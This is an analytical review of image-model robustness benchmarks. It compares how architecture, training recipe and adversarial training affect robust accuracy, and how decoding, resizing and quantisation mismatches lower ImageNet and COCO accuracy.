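Individual models can be far from the line. For a model trained on 142 million images, the size of the curated collection used to train the self-supervised model DINOv2, the line predicts a failure rate of about 30%, but the largest DINOv2 has a rate of 10.3%. The best SigLIP models, which learn from images with text, performed only about as well with about 155 times as much data. Zimmerli and colleagues attribute DINOv2's performance to careful data selection, but the models also differ in size and training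 method.

A high score may also reflect training on images similar to those in the test. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, found images resembling ImageNet-C's corruptions in LAION, a large web collection. A model trained on such data has already seen blur and compression, so its ImageNet-C score doesn't cleanly measure how it handles unfamiliar corruptions. Because web collections also contain many drawings, the same problem affects the perfect average for changes of style in Hesse and colleagues' comparison. They note, however, that models trained on images paired with text still beat other models trained on similarly large datasets on these sets.

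Li and colleagues built a new test set from six highly artificial distortions, such as rebuilding a photograph as a mosaic of other pictures. The scores of nine models pre-trained on LAION varied much more on it than on older sets, with a standard deviation of about 27 points instead of about 10. Models with similar ImageNet-C scores can therefore differ widely on less familiar noise. But Li and colleagues set the strongest distortions so that either people or a ViT-B could only guess, so low scores may partly reflect how little of the object remains visible.

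## How much of a defended model's robustness comes from its architecture?

An undefended network has practically no robust accuracy at the attack budgets that defence benchmarks use, so architecture can only help once there is a defence. Among adversarially trained ImageNet networks of similar size, architecture typically changes robust accuracy by five to nine percentage points, while the training recipe can change it by more than ten.

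### Twelve networks with the same defence

Liu and colleagues adversarially trained 12 networks for ARES-Bench, using a three-step PGD attack with a budget of 4/255. The table gives the networks' accuracy on 1,000 images under AutoAttack at the same budget.

| Network | Weights | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 24 million | 67.0% | 34.1% |
| ResNet-101 | 42 million | 71.0% | 42.2% |
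| ResNet-152 | 57 million | 72.4% | 46.7% |
| Wide ResNet-50 | 66 million | 70.5% | 39.3% |
| ViT-S | 21 million | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| ViT-B | 83 million | 74.7% | 49.7% |
| ConvNeXt-S | 48 million | 77.3% | 54.3% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 84 million | 77.2% | 56.8% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 189 million | 78.8% | 60.1% |
| Swin-S | 47 million | 76.6% | 55.6% |
| Swin-B | 84 million | 76.6% | 57.3% |
| Swin-L | 187 million | 79.7% | 62.3% |

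They also tested two adversarially trained ResNet-50s from other developers, which scored 30.9% and 36.9%. The scores of three networks with the same architecture and kind of defence therefore differ by up to six percentage points.

ResNet-101, ConvNeXt-S and Swin-S are similar in size, but the ResNet is 12.1 points behind ConvNeXt-S and 13.4 behind Swin-S. Some of the difference may come from training, because the ResNets were trained with SGD on a much shorter schedule than the others. According to the paper's appendix, the other settings were the same, which would include the augmentation.

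Two other comparisons in the table are better controlled. ViT-B, ConvNeXt-B and Swin-B have almost the same number of weights and shared a training recipe, but ViT-B is 7.1 points behind ConvNeXt-B and 7.6 behind Swin-B. ResNet-152 and Wide ResNet-50 also shared a recipe, and the deeper ResNet-152 is 7.4 points ahead although it has fewer weights. This fits the earlier finding that deep, narrow networks work better with adversarial training than shallow, wide ones.

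### What the training recipe adds

Liu and colleagues then kept the architecture fixed and added training techniques to Swin-S one at a time:

| Training of Swin-S | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training only | 73.9% | 48.7% |
| RandAugment added | 74.5% | 49.7% |
| Mixup added | 76.4% | 54.9% |
| Label smoothing added | 76.9% | 55.4% |
| Weight averaging added | 76.6% | 55.6% |

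The techniques add 6.9 points in total, about as much as the difference between ViT-B and Swin-B. Mixup accounts for 5.2 of them. The gains from label smoothing and weight averaging are five and two images out of 1,000, so they could be due to chance. Weight decay did not help, and the strongest setting tested lowered robust accuracy from 55.4% to 53.7%.

Mixup mostly lowered robustness to attack in RobustART's tests of undefended networks. Liu and colleagues think it helps in adversarial training because such training easily overfits to particular attack patterns, and blended images make overfitting harder. If so, Mixup makes the defence work better, and one cannot predict its effect from tests of undefended networks.

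Pre-training helped a lot against natural noise, but it hardly changed Swin-B's final score, which was 57.3% from random weights and 57.4% from weights pre-trained on ImageNet-21K. It did speed up training, and the pre-trained network was about as robust after 100 epochs as the other was at the end. Starting from the image encoder of CLIP, a model that learns to match images with text, lowered ViT-B's score from 49.7% to 42.8%.

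### A rough attribution

These results can be used to trace, step by step, how robust accuracy could rise from 0.00% for a normally trained ResNet-50 to 62.3% for an adversarially trained Swin-L. The ResNet-50 score, measured at 4/255, comes from the model table of Croce and colleagues.

| Change | Resulting network | Robust accuracy | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | ResNet-50, undefended | 0.0% | – |
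| Add the defence | ResNet-50 | 34.1% | 34.1 |
| Add layers | ResNet-101 | 42.2% | 8.1 |
| Change the architecture, optimiser and training length | Swin-S, adversarial training only | 48.7% | 6.5 |
| Improve the recipe | Swin-S, all techniques | 55.6% | 6.9 |
| Enlarge the network | Swin-L | 62.3% | 6.7 |

In this breakdown, the defence contributes a little over half of the final score, size about a quarter, and architecture and recipe about a tenth each. These shares are uncertain because ResNet-101 probably already had the augmentation that the plain Swin-S lacked, so the fourth row both changes the architecture and removes augmentation. With augmentation in both networks, the gain is 13.4 points, which still includes the effects of the optimiser and the longer training.

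The order of the steps matters even more. An undefended Swin-L would presumably also score about zero at this budget, as ResNet-50 and DeiT-S did in Bai and colleagues' tests. If the account began by changing the architecture, size and recipe, those changes would contribute nothing, and adding the defence at the end would contribute all 62.3 points. The interaction, calculated as in the earlier invented example, is

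$$I = (62.3 - 34.1) - (0 - 0) = 28.2 \text{ points},$$

which is the whole difference between the two defended networks. Averaging over the two orders would give the defence 48.2 points and everything else 14.1, but this average doesn't describe any change that a developer could make. It is more useful to ask separately what the defence adds to a given network and what the architecture adds once the defence is in place.

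Clean accuracy explains only a small part of the robustness that architecture, size and training recipe add. ResNet-50 keeps 51% of its correct answers under attack, and Swin-L keeps 78%. If ResNet-50 had Swin-L's clean accuracy but still kept 51% of its correct answers, its accuracy under attack would be about 41%, which would close less than a quarter of the 28-point gap between the two models.

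### Six architectures with four recipes

The experiments in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2023) give better-controlled evidence of how much robustness comes from architecture. They compare a ConvNeXt, a ViT and an intermediate design called Isotropic ConvNeXt. Like a ViT, the isotropic network cuts the image into 16-by-16-pixel patches and keeps the same resolution throughout, but it uses convolutions instead of self-attention. All three need similar amounts of computation and have between 22 and 29 million weights.

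Each network came in two versions, one with its usual patch input and one with a convolutional stem that shrinks the image gradually. Singh and colleagues adversarially trained all six at 4/255 with a two-step attack, then improved the recipe in three stages. They started from a fully trained undefended network instead of random weights, added heavy augmentation, and extended training from 50 to 300 epochs. These are the robust accuracies under AutoAttack on 5,000 images:

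| Network | Basic recipe | Trained start | Heavy augmentation | 300 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | 37.1% | 41.6% | 46.5% | 48.6% |
| ConvNeXt-T, convolutional stem | 37.6% | 42.2% | 47.5% | 49.5% |
| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S | 31.7% | 38.9% | 38.5% | 44.2% |
| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S, convolutional stem | 33.5% | 41.8% | 42.1% | 45.9% |
| ViT-S | 31.8% | 39.1% | 39.2% | 44.0% |
| ViT-S, convolutional stem | 34.4% | 44.3% | 44.0% | 48.1% |

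Every network gains between 11.5 and 13.7 points from the first recipe to the last. The best and worst architectures differ by 5.5 points with the last recipe. In an analysis of variance of the 24 scores, the recipe accounts for 76% of the variation, the architecture (including the stem) for 20%, and their interaction for 4%. The recipe's share would be smaller if the first recipe were less basic, and the architecture's share would be larger if the set included an old ResNet.

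A small interaction between architecture and training can still change the ranking. When both models start from trained weights and use basic augmentation, the ViT with a convolutional stem scores 2.1 points higher than the matching ConvNeXt. Heavy augmentation raises the ConvNeXt's score by 5.3 points but does not improve the ViT's, so the ConvNeXt ranks higher.

One badly chosen setting can matter more than any of these differences. When Singh and colleagues raised weight decay from 0.05 to 0.5, the ConvNeXt with a convolutional stem fell from 47.5% to 27.5%, while the matching ViT fell only from 44.0% to 37.2%. In a benchmark that used the higher value for all networks, the ViT would have appeared almost 10 points more robust.

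#### Self-attention or multiple scales?

The isotropic network also helps explain why Swin and ConvNeXt do well with adversarial training. In one passage, Liu and colleagues credit Swin's success to its combination of multi-scale structure and self-attention, but in another they credit the modern design features it shares with ConvNeXt rather than self-attention.

In the table above, ViT-S and Isotropic ConvNeXt-S are within 0.7 points of each other under every recipe when both use patches, so replacing self-attention with convolutions makes almost no difference. With a convolutional stem, the ViT leads by 0.9 to 2.5 points. The standard ConvNeXt, which works at several scales, beats the isotropic one by 2.7 to 8.0 points when both use patches. This is good evidence that multiple scales matter, although the standard ConvNeXt also starts from smaller patches and has about 28% more weights.

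#### The stem and other kinds of attack

Only the first column of the table isolates the effect of the convolutional stem, because in the other columns the networks with that stem had up to 100 extra epochs of normal training before adversarial training. In the first column, the stem adds 0.5 points for the ConvNeXt, 1.8 for the isotropic network and 2.6 for the ViT.

The stem has a much larger effect on attacks that were not used in training, and Singh and colleagues don't know why. They also tested the networks with an $\ell_2$ budget of 2 and an $\ell_1$ budget of 75. With the basic recipe, the stem raised ConvNeXt-T's robust accuracy from 28.9% to 40.2% under $\ell_2$ attacks and from 8.8% to 18.6% under $\ell_1$ attacks.

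Both the architecture's contribution to robustness and the ranking of architectures depend on the attack. After 250 epochs of adversarial training, a ConvNeXt-B with a convolutional stem had 56.1% accuracy under $\ell_\infty$ attacks, compared with 54.7% for a similar ViT-B. The ViT was more accurate under $\ell_2$ attacks (56.3% to 49.1%) and $\ell_1$ attacks (32.1% to 23.3%).

### Size, data and the top of the leaderboard

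The model tables of Croce and colleagues can also be used to estimate how network size affects robustness on CIFAR-10. They list five methods with both a WideResNet-28-10 and the deeper, wider WideResNet-70-16, which has about seven times as many weights. The larger network scores 2.3 to 3.5 points higher with each method. With one of these methods, adding layers to make the larger network about 50% bigger gains only another 0.4 points.

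Changes in data and training method have a larger effect than changes in architecture. The listed WideResNet-70-16 models range from 57.14% to 70.69% in robust accuracy. Additional training data alone raised one team's version from 57.14% to 65.87%.

The most robust CIFAR-10 network in the table is a WideResNet-94-16 from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), with 73.71% robust accuracy. The same study's WideResNet-82-8 reaches 71.59% with less than a quarter of the weights. It also beats the best standard WideResNet-70-16 by 0.9 points with about 30% of that network's weights. This improvement could come from its deeper and narrower shape, a better training recipe, or both.

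On ImageNet, the top of the table at 4/255 looked like this in May 2026:

| Model | Architecture | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIR | Swin-L | 78.62% | 59.68% |
| ARES-Bench | Swin-L | 78.92% | 59.56% |
| MeanSparse | Swin-L | 78.80% | 58.92% |
| MixedNUTS | ConvNeXtV2-L and Swin-L combined | 81.48% | 58.50% |
| ARES-Bench | ConvNeXt-L | 78.02% | 58.48% |
| MeanSparse | ConvNeXt-L | 77.92% | 58.22% |
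| Singh and colleagues | ConvNeXt-L, convolutional stem | 77.00% | 57.70% |

All seven models use a large Swin, a large ConvNeXt or both. The best ViT, a ViT-B with a convolutional stem, scores 54.66%, and the best ResNet-like network scores 48.94%. The table has no ViT-L, so the comparison with ViTs also reflects differences in size. The first two models differ by six images out of 5,000, so neither is clearly better.

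The ARES-Bench Swin-L scores 2.7 points lower here than in Liu and colleagues' test, and their ConvNeXt-L 1.6 points lower. Their sample of 1,000 images was probably a little easy. On the larger sample, Swin leads ConvNeXt by 1.1 points at the large size and 0.3 at the base size, so the two architectures are about equally robust.

MeanSparse modifies a network after training, and its Swin-L seems to be the ARES-Bench Swin-L with this step added. Bunzel gives its robust accuracy as 62.12%, which would put it clearly first. Croce and colleagues list 58.92%, probably from an additional attack, because they aim to list the lowest robust accuracy that anyone has found. The two sources also differ by 2 to 3 points for the MeanSparse models on the three CIFAR leaderboards. If the lower ImageNet figure is right, MeanSparse did not make the Swin-L more robust.

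The leaderboard has also changed little recently. In July 2026, Bunzel noted that its newest model dated from 2024.

Even in this table, it is hard to judge a model's robustness from its architecture without also knowing how it was trained. One Swin-B has 38.30% robust accuracy and another has 56.16%. Singh and colleagues list a third, from Mao and colleagues' toolkit, with 48.10%. The gap of nearly 18 points between the first two is larger than any difference between architectures in the controlled experiments.

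### Does the undefended ranking predict the defended one?

ViT was the most resistant family among Liu and colleagues' undefended networks, but after adversarial training, Swin and ConvNeXt were clearly more robust. A developer who chose the most robust undefended family to defend would therefore have chosen the wrong one.

The ranking does change for these networks, but how much depends on the recipe. ViT-B trailed ConvNeXt-B by 7.1 points in ARES-Bench. In Singh and colleagues' experiments, it trailed by 4.3 points after 50 epochs when both used patch stems, and by 1.8 points when both used convolutional stems. Other rankings did not change. ViTs beat ResNets at small budgets without a defence, and the adversarially trained ViT-S still beat ResNet-50 by 9.6 points in ARES-Bench, although their recipes differed.

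A network's clean accuracy after normal training seems to predict its robustness after adversarial training better than its undefended robustness does. Liu and colleagues adversarially trained 12 networks, 11 of which also have a normally trained version without pre-training. Across those 11, the rank correlation between the normally trained version's clean accuracy and the adversarially trained version's robust accuracy is about 0.78. The main exceptions are the two ViTs, which are more robust than their clean accuracy would predict, and Wide ResNet-50, which is less robust. This ImageNet result is suggestive at best because it covers only 11 networks and two training recipes. Wu and colleagues found an even closer relationship among the small CNNs of NAS-RobBench-201.

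Results on input size from undefended networks also may not apply to defended ones. In RobustART, undefended subnetworks that took larger images were less robust to attack. Singh and colleagues tested their defended networks on images larger than those used in training. The robust accuracy of ConvNeXt-B with a convolutional stem rose from 56.1% at 224 pixels to 57.3% at 256, even though the same $\ell_\infty$ budget lets the attacker change more values in a larger image. Clean accuracy also rose by 1.0 point, which seems to have outweighed the stronger attack. But at a budget of 8/255, increasing the size to 320 pixels lowered robust accuracy from 30.4% to 27.9%.

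### Which measurement deserves the name "intrinsic"?

One could argue that adversarial training reveals an architecture's intrinsic robustness better than normal training does. Normal training doesn't optimise for robustness, so an undefended network's score may depend on accidental properties of the solution the optimiser finds. Adversarial training trains every network to resist attacks and shows how robust each can become, which is why Liu and colleagues describe it as a way to explore the upper limit of robustness. It also separates architectures by many points at attack budgets that matter in practice, where undefended networks all fail.

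The argument is weaker because the result depends so much on the training procedure. Singh and colleagues could not train a ConvNeXt with heavy augmentation from random weights, while Liu and colleagues succeeded with similar augmentation and a longer schedule. The weight decay experiment shows a milder form of the same problem. If an architecture fails with one version of adversarial training and succeeds with another, neither score is its upper limit. A network trained against $\ell_\infty$ attacks may also rank differently under $\ell_2$ attacks, so the score depends on which attack the developer expected.

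Undefended scores also depend on a training recipe, but they measure the robustness an architecture provides without a defence, in networks as most people train and use them. That is closer to the ordinary meaning of "intrinsic", so the word fits undefended networks better, and "robustness under adversarial training" is a better name for the other quantity. The scores after adversarial training are still the relevant ones for a developer who expects attacks at 4/255.

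### The cost in clean accuracy

Adversarial training lowers clean accuracy, and the size of the drop also varies between architectures. The table gives results from Liu and colleagues on the full ImageNet validation set.

| Network | Normal training | Adversarial training | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 75.9% | 66.1% | 9.8 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.2% | 72.4% | 5.8 |
| Wide ResNet-50 | 81.5% | 70.1% | 11.4 |
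| ViT-B | 75.8% | 73.4% | 2.4 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 83.8% | 77.1% | 6.7 |
| Swin-B | 83.4% | 76.8% | 6.6 |

Within each family, larger networks lose less. The small ConvNeXt, for example, loses 7.1 points, while the large one loses 6.2. This fits Mądry and colleagues' early observation that a network needs extra capacity to withstand attacks.

ViT-B seems to lose the least clean accuracy, but this is mainly because its normally trained version is weak. Compared with the better-trained DeiT-B, which reaches 81.8%, the loss would be 8.4 points, more than for ConvNeXt-B or Swin-B.

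RobustART has a similar pattern. Adversarial training lowered ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.3% to 57.8% and ViT-B/16's from 66.6% to 60.1%. The ViT again lost much less, 6.5 points compared with 18.5, and again started from a low baseline. ResNet-50's drop is almost twice as large as in ARES-Bench, so the drop depends heavily on how developers carry out adversarial training as well as on the architecture.

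#### VanillaBench

Bunzel compared the clean accuracy of RobustBench's models with published figures for undefended networks. For each model, the gap is

$$\Delta_{\text{clean}} = \text{clean accuracy of the defended model} - \text{clean accuracy of the undefended reference},$$

so a negative gap is a loss. The table gives the mean loss in points when the reference is a network with a matching architecture.

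| Leaderboard | Models with a match | Mean loss | Exact matches | Mean loss, exact matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 96 | 7.6 | 41 | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$, 0.5 | 20 | 3.5 | 9 | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 38 | 17.5 | 10 | 14.0 |
| ImageNet, $\ell_\infty$, 4/255 | 30 | 8.5 | 30 | 8.5 |

A defended model appears to lose less when it is compared with an undefended model of the same architecture. The CIFAR-10 models in the first row lose an average of 12.0 points against the best undefended model of any kind, but about 4.4 of those points come from the comparison with stronger architectures and training recipes, not from the defence.

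The 94 inexact matches use a related network as a proxy, such as WideResNet-40-8 for WideResNet-70-16. WideResNet-40-8 is much smaller and probably less accurate than an undefended WideResNet-70-16 would be, which makes the accuracy loss look too small. One defended WideResNet-70-16 on the $\ell_2$ leaderboard even scores 0.40 points above its proxy.

The CIFAR-100 figure of 17.5 points seems too high because Bunzel appears to have compared some models with a proxy's accuracy on CIFAR-10. Bunzel reports that the top model, a WideResNet-70-16 with 75.13% clean accuracy, is 20.21 points below its proxy. That implies a proxy accuracy of 95.34%, exactly WideResNet-40-8's accuracy on CIFAR-10. An undefended WideResNet-28-10 reaches only 80.75% on CIFAR-100, and the top model is 5.6 points below that. The largest loss reported for this leaderboard, 34.48 points, implies the same wrong reference.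 The mean of 14.0 points from exact matches is therefore more reliable, although it covers only ten models.

The ImageNet matches are also less exact than the table suggests, because some models have modified stems or blocks and Bunzel matched them to the closest standard architecture. One of the 30 models appears to be the leaderboard's undefended ResNet-50. Bunzel's mean clean accuracy of 73.12% agrees with the model table of Croce and colleagues only if that network is included. Its inclusion would also explain why one supposedly defended model is 0.39 points more accurate than its reference. Without it, the mean loss of accuracy on ImageNet would be about 8.8 points.

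Even an exact match does not isolate the clean accuracy lost to the defence, because the training recipes differ. For ImageNet networks from the torchvision library, Bunzel used the accuracy from the original training recipe, not the improved one, which makes the measured loss smaller. About a quarter of the models on the main CIFAR-10 leaderboard had additional training data, which may also have raised their clean accuracy. To measure the loss directly, developers would have to train each network twice with the same data and recipe, once with adversarial examples and once without.

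## How much does accuracy change when the software or hardware changes?

An ImageNet classifier usually loses two to six percentage points of accuracy when a move to different software or hardware introduces several mismatches at once. Very small networks can lose ten. Some architectures avoid particular mismatches altogether, but for image resizing, the library that prepared the training images seems to matter more than the architecture.

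### From image file to prediction

System noise arises when a network's weights stay the same but its input or its arithmetic differs from what it had in training.

The first possible mismatch is in decoding the image file. A JPEG file doesn't store pixels. For each block of 8 by 8 pixels, it stores the strengths $S_{uv}$ of 64 wave patterns. The decoder adds the patterns together to get the pixel in row $i$ and column $j$:

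$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{u=0}^{7}\sum_{v=0}^{7} c_u c_v S_{uv} \cos\frac{(2i+1)u\pi}{16} \cos\frac{(2j+1)v\pi}{16},$$

where $c_0 = 1/\sqrt{2}$ and every other $c$ is 1. Some libraries use a faster approximation of this sum, and all of them round the result, so two decoders can give slightly different pixels.

Software then shrinks most photographs to the size the network needs. Suppose a row of four pixels with brightnesses of 200, 100, 20 and 0 has to become one pixel. Nearest-neighbour resizing copies one of the four, which gives 200 if the program counts from the left edge and 20 if it counts from the middle and rounds up. Basic bilinear interpolation averages the two central pixels, which gives 60, while averaging all four gives 80.

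Resizing methods with the same name can also differ between libraries. Basic bilinear interpolation skips many pixels when an image shrinks a lot, which turns fine texture into false patterns (aliasing). Pillow, a Python image library, prevents this by widening its filter as the image shrinks, but OpenCV's bilinear and bicubic modes do not. Even with a single common method, halving an image twice generally gives a different result from reducing it to a quarter in one step (Shocher, 2026, *A Unified Theory of Image Scaling*). *From JPEG to CUDA Batch* (2026) lists similar differences between current image-loading libraries, including in how they choose and round crops.

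Colour conversion adds more rounding. Many hardware decoders output brightness and colour separately (YUV) instead of red, green and blue. Converting a pixel with red, green and blue values of 100, 150 and 200 to YUV and back with the standard formulas gives 99, 151 and 199. Compact versions of the format also store colour at a lower resolution than brightness.

Inside the network, a max-pooling layer slides a window over a grid of features and keeps the largest value at each position. For a grid of width $W$, a window of width $K$, padding $P$ and a step of $S$, the output width is

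$$O = \left\lfloor \frac{W - K + 2P}{S} \right\rfloor + 1.$$

In a standard ResNet, $W = 112$, $K = 3$, $P = 1$ and $S = 2$, so the fraction is 55.5. Rounding it down to 55 and adding 1 gives an output 56 wide. Some hardware rounds up instead, which gives 57. The extra row and column carry through the later layers, so the final grid is 8 by 8 instead of 7 by 7.

Networks that locate objects also enlarge some of their feature grids (upsampling), and the hardware may do this with a different interpolation method from the one used in training.

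Numerical precision can change too. Networks normally train with 32-bit numbers, but many chips run faster with 16-bit numbers or 8-bit integers. To store a value $x$ as an 8-bit integer, a program divides it by a step size $s$, rounds, and adds an offset $z$. The network then effectively computes with

$$\hat{x} = s\left(\mathrm{clip}\big(\mathrm{round}(x/s) + z,\,-128,\,127\big) - z\right),$$

which differs from $x$ by up to half a step, or by more if $x$ is out of range.

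The last mismatch affects object detectors, which turn their outputs into the corners of a box. Some programs count a box from pixel 10 to pixel 19 as 9 pixels wide, and others count it as 10. If this difference moves the right and bottom edges inwards by one pixel, the box still covers 98% of a 100-by-100-pixel object but only 81% of a 10-by-10-pixel one.

### ImageNet-S and the resize mismatch

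In *Real World Robustness from Systematic Noise*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2021) built ImageNet-S to measure the effects of decoding and resizing. It contains the ImageNet validation images prepared with three decoders (Pillow, OpenCV and FFmpeg) and with nearest-neighbour, bilinear and bicubic resizing from both Pillow and OpenCV. The version in RobustART adds Lanczos, Hamming, box and area resizing, for a total of seven types. Both versions store the prepared images as arrays of numbers, so no further decoding can change them.

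Wang, Li and colleagues trained ResNet-50 with each of six resize methods and tested each trained model with all six. This table shows four of the six tests, and the spread is the standard deviation of accuracy over all six.

| Resize method in training | Pillow bilinear | Pillow nearest | OpenCV bilinear | OpenCV nearest | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pillow bilinear | 76.6% | 72.2% | 75.3% | 72.1% | 2.02 |
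| OpenCV bilinear | 75.8% | 75.3% | 76.7% | 75.2% | 0.63 |
| OpenCV nearest | 74.8% | 76.3% | 76.1% | 76.1% | 0.57 |
| All six, mixed | 76.2% | 75.9% | 76.4% | 75.8% | 0.27 |

The accuracy of the network trained with Pillow bilinear falls from 76.6% to 72.1% when the test images come from OpenCV nearest, which is about 2,240 more errors on the same 50,000 photographs. With the opposite mismatch, training on OpenCV nearest and testing on Pillow bilinear, accuracy drops by only 1.3 points. A likely reason is that Pillow's bilinear filter smooths away jagged detail, so a network trained on its images has not learned to handle it.

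In mixed training, the program picks a resize method at random as training proceeds. This cuts the spread to 0.27 and lowers accuracy on Pillow bilinear images by only 0.4 points. But training with OpenCV bilinear alone gives most of the benefit, raising the worst result from 72.1% to 75.2%. Mixing raises it by only another 0.5 points. Wang, Li and colleagues tested the mixed network only on methods used in its training, so it may do less well with an unfamiliar one.

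### What the standard deviation rewards

RobustART scores system noise by the negative standard deviation (NSD) of accuracy. If $a_{d,r}$ is a network's accuracy with decoder $d$ and resize method $r$, then

$$\mathrm{NSD} = -\sigma\big(\{a_{d,r}\}\big),$$

and a score closer to zero is better. Tang and colleagues describe the set as covering all combinations of decoder and resize method, although their account of the dataset suggests that they varied one at a time.

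Like the flip probability for ImageNet-P, this score ignores accuracy, so a network that gave every image the same label would get a perfect zero. Wang, Li and colleagues tested published ResNet-50s with and without adversarial training. The accuracy of the network without it ranged from 70.6% to 75.6%, depending on the resize method, with a spread of 2.27. The accuracy of the network trained against the largest $\ell_2$ perturbations ranged from 53.9% to 54.8%, with a spread of 0.36. The second network ranks far higher on NSD, although the first is more than 15 points more accurate under every resize method.

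Milder adversarial training made the network more robust. With an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.05, the lowest accuracy rose from 70.6% to 71.7%, while accuracy with the default method fell by only 0.4 points. Tang and colleagues found that adversarial training with a budget of 8/255 made CNNs less robust to system noise and transformers slightly more robust, so the effect seems to depend on both the budget and the network.

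An improvement under a new setting also counts as instability when measured by standard deviation, and the result depends heavily on how developers prepared the training images. In the table above, changing only the training resize method lowers ResNet-50's standard deviation from 2.02 to 0.57. When Wang, Li and colleagues compared 13 ready-made ResNets, MobileNetV2s and RegNetXs, the standard deviation ranged only from 0.47 to 0.87.

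### SysNoise and the accuracy drop

*SysNoise* (2023) covers more of the path from file to prediction and uses a simpler score:

$$\Delta\mathrm{ACC} = \mathrm{ACC}_{\text{original}} - \mathrm{ACC}_{\text{SysNoise}}.$$

The drop in accuracy measures what a user loses by switching away from the setup used in training, and an improvement counts in the network's favour. A network that is equally inaccurate on every setup would show no drop, but the benchmark makes this easy to spot by reporting the original accuracy next to each drop. The table gives losses in percentage points for some of the benchmark's ImageNet classifiers. The figures for decoders and resizing are averages over several alternatives.

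| Network | Original accuracy | Decoder | Resize | Colour | 8-bit | Pooling | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCUNet | 63.4% | 0.41 | 4.02 | 0.20 | 0.04 | – | 9.97 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.4% | 0.98 | 0.75 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 1.24 | 3.95 |
| MobileNetV2-1.4 | 75.8% | 1.01 | 1.65 | 0.10 | 0.53 | – | 5.04 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 76.8% | 0.75 | 1.70 | 0.15 | 0.19 | – | 4.39 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 83.4% | 0.29 | 0.45 | 0.17 | 0.26 | – | 2.32 |
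| ViT-Tiny | 75.6% | 1.04 | 0.99 | 0.46 | 0.68 | – | 3.21 |
| ViT-Base | 84.6% | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.93 | 1.12 | – | 2.89 |
| Swin-Base | 83.5% | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.97 | 0.55 | – | 3.59 |

The combined losses are large enough to cancel the benefit of a bigger network. ResNet-50 falls below the original accuracy of ResNet-34, and EfficientNet-B4 falls below that of EfficientNet-B3. MCUNet, designed for a microcontroller with 320 KB of memory, does worst, and one resize method alone lowers its accuracy by 9.3 points.

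The accuracy lost to one mismatch depends on whether others are present. In ResNet-50, switching to 8-bit integers lowers accuracy by 0.06 points on its own but by 1.09 points when other mismatches are already present.

Among these classifiers, only the ResNets have the kind of max-pooling layer that the rounding rule affects, so changing the rule can't reduce the other networks' accuracy. Other differences could come from either the architecture or the training recipe, because each network kept its original recipe. MobileNetV2-1.4 and EfficientNet-B0, both lightweight CNNs, lose about twice as much to resizing as ResNet-50, although their accuracy is similar. The transformers lose more to colour conversion than the CNNs do. ViT-Base's high accuracy also suggests that it was pre-trained on extra data, since DeiT-B reached only 81.8% without it.

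#### Is the decoder loss really about decoding?

The decoder column probably overstates the effect of decoding. The *SysNoise* classifiers were trained on images from DALI, NVIDIA's loading library, which can handle both decoding and resizing. Wang, Li and colleagues' figures help separate the effects of decoding and resizing. Their ready-made ResNet-50 scored 78.14% with DALI and 77.40% with Pillow decoding and Pillow bilinear resizing. Keeping the Pillow decoder but resizing with OpenCV bilinear raised accuracy to 78.00%, so changing the resize method recovered most of the apparent decoder loss. The Pillow, OpenCV and FFmpeg decoders gave accuracies within about 0.03 points of each other.

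The detectors in *SysNoise* support this explanation. They trained on images from Pillow, and changing the decoder cost them only about 0.02 points.

Results for mixing decoders are harder to trust. Wang, Li and colleagues report that mixing cut ResNet-50's spread to 0.07, and that a Pillow-trained network lost 1.1 points on FFmpeg images. *SysNoise* repeats these numbers, but its appendix also gives the same rows of results for a neural-network decoder instead of FFmpeg, so at least one of the labels must be wrong.

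#### Comparison with RobustART

RobustART's five most stable networks are EfficientNet-B4, DenseNet-201, ResNeXt-50, ResNeXt-101 and ResNet-152. Tang and colleagues conclude that CNNs withstand system noise better than transformers.

The two benchmarks' results agree on EfficientNet-B4, which also has the smallest combined loss in *SysNoise*. Its input size, normally 380 by 380 pixels, may help. Software shrinks photographs less than for a network with a 224-pixel input, so different resize methods produce more similar images.

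*SysNoise* and RobustART give different results for transformers. In *SysNoise*, ViT-Small and ViT-Base have smaller combined losses than every ResNet, RegNetX and MobileNetV2. The pooling mismatch, which RobustART does not test, accounts for some of the ResNets' disadvantage. But ViT-Base also loses less to resizing than ResNet-101 does (0.43 points versus 0.62). The training recipe could explain much of the rest, since the tuned recipe alone reduced ViT-B/16's spread in RobustART from 0.65 to 0.41. Because the models in *SysNoise* don't share a recipe, its results can't show that transformers are intrinsically more stable. RobustART's recipe, in turn, may understate how stable they can be.

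### Detection and segmentation

Object detectors lose more accuracy than classifiers. Their usual score, mean average precision (mAP), depends on both the labels and how well the predicted boxes fit. *SysNoise* tests Faster R-CNN, a standard detector built on a classification network, on COCO, a collection of everyday scenes.

| Classification network in Faster R-CNN | Original mAP | Upsampling | Pooling | Box rounding | Combined loss | mAP left |
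|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 36.76 | 1.28 | 2.50 | 2.29 | 10.25 | 26.51 |
| ResNet-50 | 37.36 | 1.66 | 3.14 | 2.39 | 10.67 | 26.69 |
| MobileNetV2 | 30.32 | 0.96 | – | 2.23 | 3.45 | 26.87 |

With its original software, the ResNet-50 detector leads the MobileNetV2 detector by 7 points, but with all the mismatches it falls slightly behind. MobileNetV2 loses almost as much as ResNet-50 to box rounding. A large part of its robustness advantage comes from having no max-pooling layer of this kind.

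Segmentation networks, which label every pixel, show a similar pattern. DeepLabV3 with a ResNet-50 loses 4.5 points on street scenes, nearly all of it from pooling and upsampling. Resizing the input lowers its score by only 0.02 points. U-Net loses 2.9 points in total, and the pooling mismatch does not affect it.

### Language models

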